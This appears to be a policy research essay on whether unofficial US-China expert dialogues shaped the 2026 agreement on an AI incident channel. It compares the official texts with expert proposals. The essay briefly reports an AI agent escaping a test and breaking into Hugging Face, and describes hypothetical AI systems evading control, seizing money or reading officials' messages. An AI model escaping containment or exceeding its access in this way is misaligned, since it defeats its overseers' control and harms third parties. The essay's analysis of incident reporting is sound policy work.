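Historians can say more about the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence system around Moscow. American scientists at Pugwash argued that such defences would make both countries less safe, because if one could protect itself, the other would build more missiles to get through. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this case to Soviet colleagues at a 1964 conference in India.

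At first the argument had little visible effect on Soviet policy. When Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected it and insisted that defence was moral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined this change in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using interviews and Soviet sources that became available after the Cold War. He argued that Soviet scientists who had discussed the subject with Americans helped persuade their own leaders. Some of these scientists held senior posts and could reach people in power, much like the participants convenors look for today.

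Soviet leaders also had other reasons to limit both countries' missile defences. Their own were expensive and worked badly, and the United States had started building some too. But Pugwash is stronger evidence than the US–China cases because Soviet leaders are known to have changed their minds, adopting a view that scientists had brought in from abroad. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its leaders thought about AI and nuclear weapons before the Lima meeting.

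The Pugwash case also took a long time to establish. Researchers could see little of the Soviet side until the Soviet Union collapsed, and they have no comparable access to the Chinese side.

### How researchers look for effects

Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia for *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a book from the research organisation RAND. Kaye distinguishes three effects. Participants may change their own views, they may spread new ideas among experts, journalists and politicians at home, and governments may eventually act on those ideas. Kaye found much more evidence of changed views than of changed policy, partly because researchers can interview participants, while ministries rarely explain where their ideas came from.

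Participants in Shanahan's series learned something from an exercise in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit another's aircraft and kill the pilot. The organisers used invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. The players soon realised that with relations as tense as those between the United States and China, neither country would believe it had been an accident. A government could hope to prove that it was one only if it had already done a lot of work on safety and openness.

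The former official who described the exercise to DefenseScoop called it "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had until then preferred to discuss general principles. The group went on to draft guidelines for testing military AI. These were to include rules for how a country investigates an accident, so that the other could trust the result without being allowed to send its own investigators. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant suggested a 75 percent safety level and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The official was not sure whether this was a joke.

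By Kaye's scheme, this is evidence that participants changed their minds. It comes from an American describing what the Chinese had learned, and it does not show that either country's armed forces now test their weapons differently. The American team's contacts with the Pentagon at least brought the ideas to people who could use them. It is unknown whether anything similar happened in Beijing.

Researchers also cannot easily measure the effect of unofficial talks by comparing how much governments cooperated in two similar disputes, one with talks and one without. People tend to organise dialogues where they think the danger is great or an agreement is possible, so the two disputes would differ from the start. And participants have more reason to talk about a success than about a series of meetings that led nowhere.

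### Can people outside government make a difference?

Hass has heard scepticism about Track Two both in government and since leaving it. Sceptics object that outsiders have no authority to promise anything and may not know what their own government is planning. They also argue that two governments that want an agreement can negotiate it themselves, and that professors and retired officials cannot make unwilling governments agree.

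David Edelman accepts that people in Track Two "are not the government" and should never claim better access than official negotiators. He says they can contribute ideas by looking for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, including some officials would not have thought of. Officials do not have time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study of every question, so they rely on people who do. Because a government can deny any connection with the results, it risks little by letting experts explore an idea that might fail.

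Edelman compared this with a UN cybersecurity expert group he took part in, whose conclusions governments could adopt or ignore. The comparison is a little generous to Track Two, because governments nominate the members of such UN groups and so have some stake in the outcome.

The most convincing argument for unofficial talks is that they allow more time. The Brookings and CISS teams had met nine times by February 2024, while the two governments spent one day on AI in Geneva. But the extra time helps only if officials use the resulting work, and there is little sign that they did in Geneva.

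Edelman's reply deals well with the charge that outsiders are useless, but less well with the complaint that they cannot help when governments do not want to agree. Scott Kennedy, who made a similar concession to NPR, sees Track Two as a "road map" of how each side might react, which can buy time and prepare for new official contacts, but says it cannot make up for a lack of political leadership. The military talks support this view, because Washington was already looking for a way to resume them.

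Deniability also makes the influence of unofficial talks harder to prove, a drawback Edelman did not mention. A government that can disown a failed idea can just as easily adopt a good one without saying where it came from. The only evidence of influence is then the experts' own claims, unless an official who used the idea confirms it, as Beran did.

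## What did the two governments agree about AI incidents?

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their governments have published only a few sentences about either. Neither government has said publicly which events count as incidents, who would send or receive a warning, or what should happen after one. According to Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed in November that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, but there seems to be no published text of that agreement.

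### From Beijing to New York

At the Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to talk about AI but did not settle when or about what. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who confirmed the decision, said the presidents had "constructive exchanges" and spoke of a need to develop AI and improve its governance, Xinhua reported. The White House publicly emphasized trade. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May had a headline about historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

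By September the official talks still had not begun. Xiao called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any. That month Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren wrote in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, that they expected officials to meet within weeks. Scott Singer told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that the Chinese worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Singer thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

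It is unclear whether officials met separately about AI in mid-September. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China* on Wednesday 16 September that AI talks would take place that weekend. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the same weekend for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, despite its title, and ends with a single sentence on AI.

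The simplest explanation is that the AI talks were part of the trade talks. Both documents released after the Washington summit fit this explanation, because they refer to the "next exchange" on AI, as if one had already taken place. But specialists could have met separately that weekend without either government announcing it.

If the two sets of talks were the same, economic officials had taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva. The Geneva arrangement did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Bessent and He already met regularly about tariffs, so they could add AI without needing a new forum. But a tariff dispute could now delay talks about AI accidents.

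### What Bessent proposed

On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI to other activities that cross borders and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Sedensky (2026) reported these remarks for the Associated Press in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*.

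Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the proposal would go to the two presidents for consideration. It also quoted Greer as saying that American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Chips had dominated the Geneva meeting, so leaving them out removed the most obvious cause of another failure. But Greer was speaking for the American side, and Xinhua's sentence on AI does not show whether He had agreed to this or had not raised the subject.

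Leaving chips out also meant that China could gain nothing on chips from the AI talks, and that no agreement reached there would stop Washington from tightening its chip controls. Beijing may have decided that a warning system was worth having anyway. It would require little of China, which has good reason to want early notice if an American model escapes from a test.

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted the proposal. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was already calling the mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy. Calling it an outcome was premature that Sunday, but the presidents announced something similar within a week.

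### The two texts

The White House posted its account of Xi's visit late on 25 September, Washington time. China published a list of eight outcomes the next day, with AI seventh. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) with Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
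| Its purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No mention |

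The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly drafted them together. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times story, printed the two versions one after the other. The Chinese wording would have ruled out a meeting in October, which "by November" would have allowed, but the difference may just be careless editing.

The two governments differ more noticeably over the name, but they probably mean the same thing, because the White House uses "super intelligence" simply as a new name for AI. The Chinese list keeps "AI" throughout, so there is no public sign from Beijing that Xi agreed to the change. Pearl (2026) joked in *Trump Gets Xi to Agree to Call AI 'Super Intelligence'* that Xi would normally use the Chinese term anyway. In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. If an official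 read "SI incidents" in that sense, the channel would not cover most accidents with today's models.

In New York, Bessent had described a US proposal for a "notification mechanism", but the presidents agreed to a "communication channel". A notification mechanism suggests that each government will tell the other about certain events, while a channel might be only a telephone number that either may use if it wants to. Bessent had also limited the proposal to incidents that could affect national security, and neither text contains that condition.

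The wording may be vaguer because China was willing to accept a line but not a duty to report, or because the two sides settled the details in private and kept them out of public documents. The day after the announcement, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would tell the other.

### What each side left out

Neither AI passage mentions chips, AI companies or the accusations about distillation. They also don't include the reservations officials from both countries expressed around the same time.

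Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in.

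In Beijing on 28 September, a foreign journalist told Guo Jiakun that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach, with its narrow focus on safety and warnings, than the broader rules China had long supported, and asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's Chinese service published the question. Guo replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's account of the reply mentions the dialogue between the two governments but not the incident channel.

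The channel suits both governments partly because it is so modest. Washington can say that a bilateral channel is not global governance, and Beijing can say that it takes nothing away from the UN. This also suggests how much further they could go. Both might accept an agreement to share test results, but Washington would not accept a new international body, and Beijing would find it hard to accept standards written by the United States.

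In addition to the eight numbered outcomes, the Chinese list includes an agreement that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. But separate communication lines for military crises and AI could cause confusion. If a software failure caused a military drone to attack a ship, officers might use the military line while civilian officials used the AI line, and their messages might conflict.

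### What an incident channel has to specify

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. An officer could tell from this short agreement when to send a message and what else to do. The American and Chinese governments have published nothing about AI that would give an official that much guidance.

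| What has to be settled | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count | "AI incidents", or "SI incidents" | Any definition, the level of harm, whether near misses count |
| Who sends a message | One of the two governments | The agency, and how it learns of an incident from a company |
| Who receives it | The other government | The agency, and whether someone is always on duty |
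| How the recipient knows it is real | Nothing | The type of line, any codes, a backup |
| What it contains | Nothing | The form, the language, the minimum details |
| What follows | Nothing | A deadline for replying, further contacts, any offer of help |

Bessent's condition, that an incident could affect national security, would set a high threshold for notifying the other government. Washington could reasonably have decided that Beijing did not need to know about the attack on Hugging Face in the summer, because both companies involved were American and the damage was limited. Chinese network engineers would have disagreed, because an agent that broke out of a test and into one company's computers could just as easily have broken into theirs. A lower threshold would cover such cases, but officials might then receive so many messages that they stopped reading them carefully.

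*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a Substack post by logogram, instead lists types of incident. Its provisional recommendations cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, and unintended effects across borders. They would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

It makes sense to keep espionage and sabotage out of a channel meant for shared dangers, since neither government will report its own hacking. But victims often cannot tell at first whether a state is responsible, as in the power-grid example. If officials had to rule out a state attack before using the channel, they would be silent during the hours when a message could help most. It would be better to let a government report an incident of unknown origin, then move the matter elsewhere if evidence of a state attack appeared.

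The theft of a powerful American model's weights, the files needed to run it, would also be a hard case. Chinese companies could be among the first victims, which is a reason to warn Beijing. But American investigators would probably suspect China of the theft, and a warning would reveal to Beijing how much they had noticed. Few officials would send one unless the rules clearly required it, and perhaps not even then.

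Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated the channel, but his department does not lead the defence of American computer networks. The Americans could have the White House, the State Department or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency send and receive the messages. China's Ministry of State Security follows AI incidents closely, as its public warning about Hugging Face showed. But it is an intelligence service, so Americans would hesitate to send it details of an unrepaired flaw. China's foreign ministry would worry them less but might take longer to find someone who understood the message.

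Developers usually learn of an incident first, so company lawyers could delay use of the channel unless each country requires its developers to report quickly. Neither text mentions such a requirement. The two governments would not need identical laws, but each would want to know that the other had some way of finding out about incidents.

A call may also go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Making or refusing a call can be a political gesture. A duty officer who confirms receipt of a written message concedes much less than a minister who takes a call.

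According to Berkowitz, some have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text from the start, which left less room for mistranslation, and its operators test it every hour. Text has another advantage now that AI can imitate a voice, because a criminal who faked a spoken warning from Washington might persuade Chinese officials to disconnect part of their own power grid.

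The channel also needs a backup that does not depend on the public internet. An AI agent spreading through networks could disrupt the connection officials planned to use, or read their messages if it had broken into a computer that handled them. Officials could still communicate through ordinary diplomatic contacts, such as embassies, but that would be slower.

logogram recommends keeping the channel in regular use, with exchanges when there is no emergency. Officials would then know one another and notice a message that looked wrong. They would also find out in good time if a telephone number had changed.

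logogram would limit messages between the two countries to technical information. A useful first message might include what kind of system is involved, when the trouble began, whether the developer can stop it, and which signs the other country's engineers should look for. It need not explain the software flaw the system exploited, because engineers can search for a suspicious file without knowing how it got in, and a full description of the flaw would help the recipient's hackers as well as its defenders. But sometimes the recipient can protect itself only by repairing the flaw, and the sender would then have to choose between keeping the flaw secret and giving a useful warning.

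Describing an incident in plain facts would also avoid some of the problems the Brookings and CISS glossaries exposed. "The developer cannot shut the system down" means much the same in both languages, but "loss of control" does not. An agreed form with a few such statements would help an official writing under pressure more than a long list of definitions would.

Under logogram's proposal, the channel would be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments. Governments would find this easier to accept, but silence would be hard to interpret. If Beijing asked about a break-in and heard nothing for a day, it could not tell whether Washington was hiding something, still investigating, or unwilling to answer. A voluntary arrangement could still include a promise to acknowledge every message within an hour or two and to name a contact for questions.

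Before the summit, Samm Sacks described a more ambitious version to ThePrint, a channel where the two sides would share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents. Joint monitoring would require regular contact between specialists, and probably some exchange of data about incidents at private companies. The September texts don't provide for joint monitoring, though the two governments could discuss it in the new dialogue.

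Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that meets regularly and keeps to a narrow subject. They model it on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from that agreement that the two countries can sustain such talks when both see some practical or strategic value in them.

The weakness of this approach is that China could cut off an AI channel in a crisis over Taiwan. It broke off the maritime talks, among other contacts, in August 2022, just when a collision would have been especially dangerous. The governments could reduce this risk by separating the line from the meetings, so that duty officers kept exchanging messages even when their superiors had stopped talking. Beijing might still cut both to show its anger, but it would then lose warnings that protected its own networks.

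### November

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a gala held by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The next day *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent had said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. This could mean that officials had held the exchange promised for November, or it could refer to the September agreement, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

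On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Xiao had advised against this kind of timing, but the meeting went ahead, which suggests that the two sides could keep the chip dispute separate from their talks, at least for that week.

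Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions "other safeguards" but does not describe them.

Bessent described the agreement's scope in different ways during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved.

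A rule about any military decision would cover more than a rule about starting major operations. Some warships, for example, have defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule might forbid these guns, or at least require a human to approve each shot. The second would not affect them, and it would also allow a commander to approve an attack and then leave AI to choose hundreds of targets.

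"Involved" is also vague. Bessent's version covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it sets a weaker standard, because someone who only glances at a screen and presses a button would count as involved. The Brookings and CISS teams had used a similarly vague term, "appropriate" human oversight.

The evidence that Xi agreed to any of this is also thin. His call in Shenzhen for human control of AI is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions no new agreement. The presidents may have exchanged general remarks that Bessent then described as an agreement, or they may have reached a real understanding that their officials have yet to write down. Neither government can hold the other to any agreement until there is a text.

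In the same interview Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He said the competition would not affect the military agreement, because both sides wanted a human involved whoever was ahead. That is plausible for a decision to start a war but less convincing for air defence or cyber operations, where the side that waits for human approval may lose and each government would have to trust the other to wait too.

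In his Shenzhen speech against "globalist regulation" of AI, Trump ruled out the kind of UN-led agreement China would most like. He did not rule out the incident channel or a promise between two presidents, and Kratsios had made the same distinction in September. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are also due to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, both left unsettled in Shenzhen, so they will have less time for the details of the channel.

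## Did the 2026 dialogues shape the official talks?

The published evidence does not show that the 2026 dialogues produced either the official talks on AI or the incident channel. Several participants had recommended something like the channel before Bessent proposed it on 20 September. But American officials were already talking about one on 10 May, so the summer meetings that Samm Sacks described to NPR came too late to be the source of the idea. The dialogues could still have affected details that the governments have kept private, or made Beijing more willing to agree.

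### What experts had proposed

The idea of a US–China hotline for AI emergencies predates the 2026 meetings: Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published a proposal for one in June 2024. In one of its scenarios, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that anything the system does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is amassing money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

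Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Ryan Hass interviewed Kyle Chan, a Brookings colleague who studies Chinese technology, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* They said the two countries should set up formal and informal emergency channels for AI incidents, which would help them share information during an attack and work out who was responsible. Chan also wanted them to exchange limited information about attempts to misuse AI, such as the prompts attackers had tried. Shared but nonbinding safety guidelines would stop criminals from switching to whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. Hass belongs to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but it is unclear whether Chan does.

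Xiao Qian made a similar recommendation at about the same time. In an essay in the June collection from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao asks the two countries to strengthen their communication channels for major AI incidents but does not say how. The essay refers to Trump's "upcoming visit", so Xiao must have written it before the middle of May.

Not all experts who knew these talks well saw an incident channel as the obvious next step. Singer, writing for Carnegie on 13 May, the day before the summit, advised starting with how to test models and did not mention a hotline or notification system.

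By September Xiao had become more specific. In an article of 3 September, 17 days before Bessent announced the American proposal, Xiao listed the events the two governments should be able to discuss quickly:

- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by the most advanced models
- significant cyber events involving AI
- large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure
- newly discovered vulnerabilities in AI systems

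Xiao thought it more practical to begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism.

Paul Triolo, who attended the digital economy dialogue, also thought a "crisis management mechanism" would be possible, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In July, he told Reuters he expected the governments to first try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

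The most detailed design for a channel came from Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who are not known to take part in the dialogues. They wrote about it on logogram after the May summit. The channel would cover sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. It would not cover slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

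They also suggested that the State Department could run the American end of the phone line, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. On the Chinese end, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. In September, Godek and Elmgren, writing for the same institute, proposed that the two sides also review each incident together afterwards.

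### The proposals beside the official terms

The table compares these proposals with the September texts and American officials' statements about them. "Absent" means only that the published terms do not mention something. The governments may have rejected it, never considered it or settled it in private.

| Element | Who proposed it, and when | Official terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI emergencies | Lawfare, June 2024; Hass and Chan and Tsinghua CISS, before 14 May 2026 | Agreed in September | Match |
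| No trade of chips for safety | Singer, 13 May | US kept chip controls off the agenda, 20 September | Match |
| Exchange of testing methods | Tsinghua CISS, before 14 May; Singer, 13 May | Not in the September texts; Bessent expected it in November | Later match |
| Early focus on non-state actors | Hass and Chan, before 14 May; Xiao, 3 September | Not mentioned | Absent |
| Sharing information about misuse | Hass and Chan, before 14 May | Not mentioned | Absent |
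| Definition or list of incidents | logogram, after the May summit; Xiao, 3 September | Not mentioned | Absent |
| Contact points in particular agencies | logogram, after the May summit; Xiao, 3 September | Not mentioned | Absent |
| Joint review after an incident | Godek and Elmgren, September | Not mentioned | Absent |
| No new restrictions just before talks | Xiao, 3 September | Not mentioned; US moved to tighten chip rules on 16 November | Absent |
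| National security threshold | None of these | Bessent, 20 September; not in the September texts | New, then dropped |
| The name "super intelligence" | None of these | White House text only | New |

The matches are all broad ideas that many people could have had independently. The governments did not adopt any of the more distinctive ideas, such as Xiao's five kinds of event or the joint review. Adopting one of those would have given reason to suspect that someone had read the proposal.

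The most surprising omission is non-state actors, which both officials and experts had stressed in the spring. In May, according to logogram, Bessent said that the two countries would start discussing, probably within four to eight weeks, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from such groups. Four months later, neither text mentioned the protocol or the groups. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei had also reported that American officials meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The texts also omit this idea, which was close to one of Chan's suggestions. Both subjects may come under the "risks" that the new dialogue is supposed to cover.

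The official outcome most resembles the logogram proposal. Elmgren and Koh, two researchers outside the known dialogues, wanted a channel for communication only, with no enforceable commitments. Bessent presented the American plan in much the same way, but the similarity does not prove that their proposal influenced it.

### How strong is the evidence?

Four kinds of evidence could link an unofficial dialogue to an official agreement. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

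| Evidence | Public record for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Participants published the idea before the governments agreed to it | Yes |
| The same people took part in the unofficial and official talks | No known case |
| An official says the idea came from a dialogue | No known case |
| A document shows the idea passing into government | No known case |

Chan's interview and Xiao's first essay both came before the Beijing summit, but they are limited evidence of influence because neither can be dated closely enough to show that it came before a US briefing on 10 May. At that briefing, officials told reporters that they wanted to use the summit to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Participants may have suggested a channel in private much earlier.

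Ideas may also have moved from the government to the experts. Hass opened the interview by noting that Treasury officials had already said the presidents would discuss AI security and threats from non-state actors, and then asked Chan about those topics. Experts who want officials to read their work have good reason to write about what is already on the agenda. Sarah Beran describes something similar in her account of the military talks, in which officials in an earlier administration used Track Two meetings to try out their own ideas.

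Nobody on the published participant lists is known to have joined the 2026 negotiations. Bessent and Jamieson Greer led the American side in New York, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side. But lower-ranking officials, whose names are not public, kept talking into the Monday. One of them could have attended a Track 1.5 meeting or worked with someone who did.

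Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Cabinet members usually credit the president, so this is weak evidence of where the idea came from. Beran discussed the 2023 use of Track Two only after leaving government, and a similar account of 2026 could still appear in a few years.

Participants make general claims about their influence but offer few examples. The summary of the podcast that Brookings recorded in Geneva says that Track Two dialogues play "an important role in shaping policy discussions", which is a much smaller achievement than shaping an agreement. In the podcast, Edelman and Hass did not identify any decision in 2026 that the dialogue had affected.

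The wording that the dialogues share with the official agreement is too common to be good evidence of influence. The governments agreed on a "communication channel", and Chan and Xiao had both used nearly the same phrase, but so had the officials on 10 May, and diplomats use it often. More distinctive shared wording could serve as documentary evidence.

Two Chinese texts provide an example of a convincing match. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), dated 17 May, calls AI a "foundational technology" with major economic, military and geopolitical implications. It also warns that governments may struggle to tell a technical malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack, which is dangerous in a crisis. Xiao's first essay makes both points in almost the same words. One text probably drew on the other, or both drew on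 an earlier one.

The governments have published only a few short sentences about AI incidents, too little for such a comparison. If they publish a definition of an incident, readers could compare it with Xiao's list and the glossaries from Brookings and CISS. For example, a definition that counted terrorists learning about weapons as a "loss of control" would suggest that it drew on Chinese sources, though perhaps on the national framework that Li Qiang used rather than on the dialogue.

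### Possible routes into government

The most direct way for participants to influence the official talks was to brief government officials. Some American participants, such as those in Jack Shanahan's group, already had contacts at the Pentagon, but in 2026 the Treasury was in charge. Participants who had spent years getting to know defence officials may have needed new contacts in a department that had not previously led work on AI risks.

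Former officials can help because they know what a negotiator needs. Hass, for example, in effect ran Xi's previous state visit to the United States, according to Edelman. In July, Brookings published Hass's advice that the two sides should agree on an agenda and on what they expected to achieve before they met. The American decision to exclude chips in advance was consistent with this advice, but officials who had read about the failure in Geneva could have drawn the same lesson without Hass.

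Other former officials argued publicly for dialogue, as Chow reported in July. They presented it as a way to learn about China, which suited an administration that distrusted international rules and could have made its officials more comfortable with the talks they had already agreed to in May.

Chinese think tanks may have had a better opportunity to shape the official talks. Washington proposed the incident channel and Beijing had to decide whether to accept it, so advice from a trusted institute such as CISS could have mattered. CISS had discussed AI risks with Americans for almost seven years and could have explained to Chinese officials what the Americans probably wanted.

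But the proposal also fitted existing Chinese policy. Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI in a July speech in Shanghai, according to Xiao. China's 2025 emergency plan already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to logogram. Beijing had still not published an agenda for the talks when Xiao's September article appeared, so if it had accepted Xiao's ideas by then, it had not said so publicly.

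Ideas can also spread without meetings. The Fudan researchers summarised a Brookings analysis that called for working channels on incident notification, risk categories and crisis communication. A Chinese official who had never spoken to an American expert could have learned of the proposal from their summary. Because the dialogues' members publish much of what they think, it is harder to credit the dialogues with shaping the official talks.

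Bessent, the chief American negotiator, spoke on 10 November at the gala of the National Committee, which runs Track Two dialogues. He said the two countries expected to exchange testing methods and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments had agreed on the channel more than six weeks earlier, so the event cannot have influenced that decision. Members may have had a chance to press him on the details that were still open.

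### Other explanations

The AI systems themselves gave governments plenty of reason to act. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, which alarmed both Washington and Beijing. Elmgren and Koh think the model changed the Trump administration's approach to advanced AI and led to an executive order that strengthened government oversight. Mythos came out early enough to explain why American officials were discussing a channel by 10 May.

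Incidents over the summer may explain why the plan for an official channel changed, though they came too late to explain the original plan. In May officials spoke of a channel on "AI matters" in general, and by September Bessent was proposing that each government notify the other of incidents. Between those months, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The administration also pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Officials who had just dealt with such a case probably didn't need academics to tell them that AI incidents cross borders.

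The same events influenced the experts. Xiao's September article cites the Hugging Face case, and its list of incidents is much more detailed than anything in the spring essay. Officials and experts may have reached similar conclusions because they were reading the same news.

AI companies also called for action. OpenAI asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But this came in the week of the Washington summit, probably after Bessent made his proposal that Sunday. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down came eight days before the proposal, but four months after officials first mentioned a channel.

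Companies may have made similar requests in private much earlier. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk attended the state dinner for Xi on 24 September, which suggests they had easier access to the White House than most Track Two participants. However, the September texts contain neither of Amodei's main requests.

The role of trade negotiators better explains the form of the agreement. Reuters reported before the May summit that the two countries' trade teams were coordinating the AI talks. The Fudan researchers therefore expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls, but Greer kept chip controls out.

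The negotiators also had a deadline, since they met in New York four days before Xi was due at the White House. Hass had pointed out in July that the presidents had raised expectations of progress by announcing the talks so soon before another meeting. Because the channel had no stated duties, both leaders could announce it without giving anything up. That would explain the vague wording at least as well as any expert advice would.

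Mythos explains the interest in May, the summer incidents explain the focus on notification, and the trade negotiators' deadline explains the modest result. Together, these explanations cover most of what is known. The governments would probably have agreed to something similar without the dialogues.

It is less clear why Beijing accepted so quickly. On 21 September it had not said whether it liked the American proposal, but five days later it confirmed the channel. China has a poor record of answering crisis lines. According to logogram, it left calls on the hotline between the two capitals unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

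The dialogues could most plausibly have made a difference by helping Chinese officials, over years of discussion with Americans, to see a warning about an AI accident as useful rather than as a trap. There is no direct evidence that they did. The two governments had also had since May to discuss the matter privately, and agreeing to a channel is easy when either side can still choose not to answer.

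### Did Washington want the help?

In their published comments, participants discuss the administration's interest in AI more than its interest in their work. The administration could take AI seriously without consulting the people who have studied it longest. In Geneva, Edelman said it was remarkable for AI to be among the top five subjects at a meeting of the two presidents, and saw continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations. This was a change from the transition, when Jake Sullivan had found the incoming team uninterested.

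There are some signs that the administration preferred to leave decisions to its most senior people. Bessent told the National Committee's gala that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Experts usually have most influence on mid-level officials, who prepare options for their superiors. If the presidents and a few trusted negotiators make the decisions, experts have fewer such officials to persuade. The National Security Council's apparently smaller role, which Beran had noted before the May summit, suggests that experts had lost some of their usual ways to influence policy.

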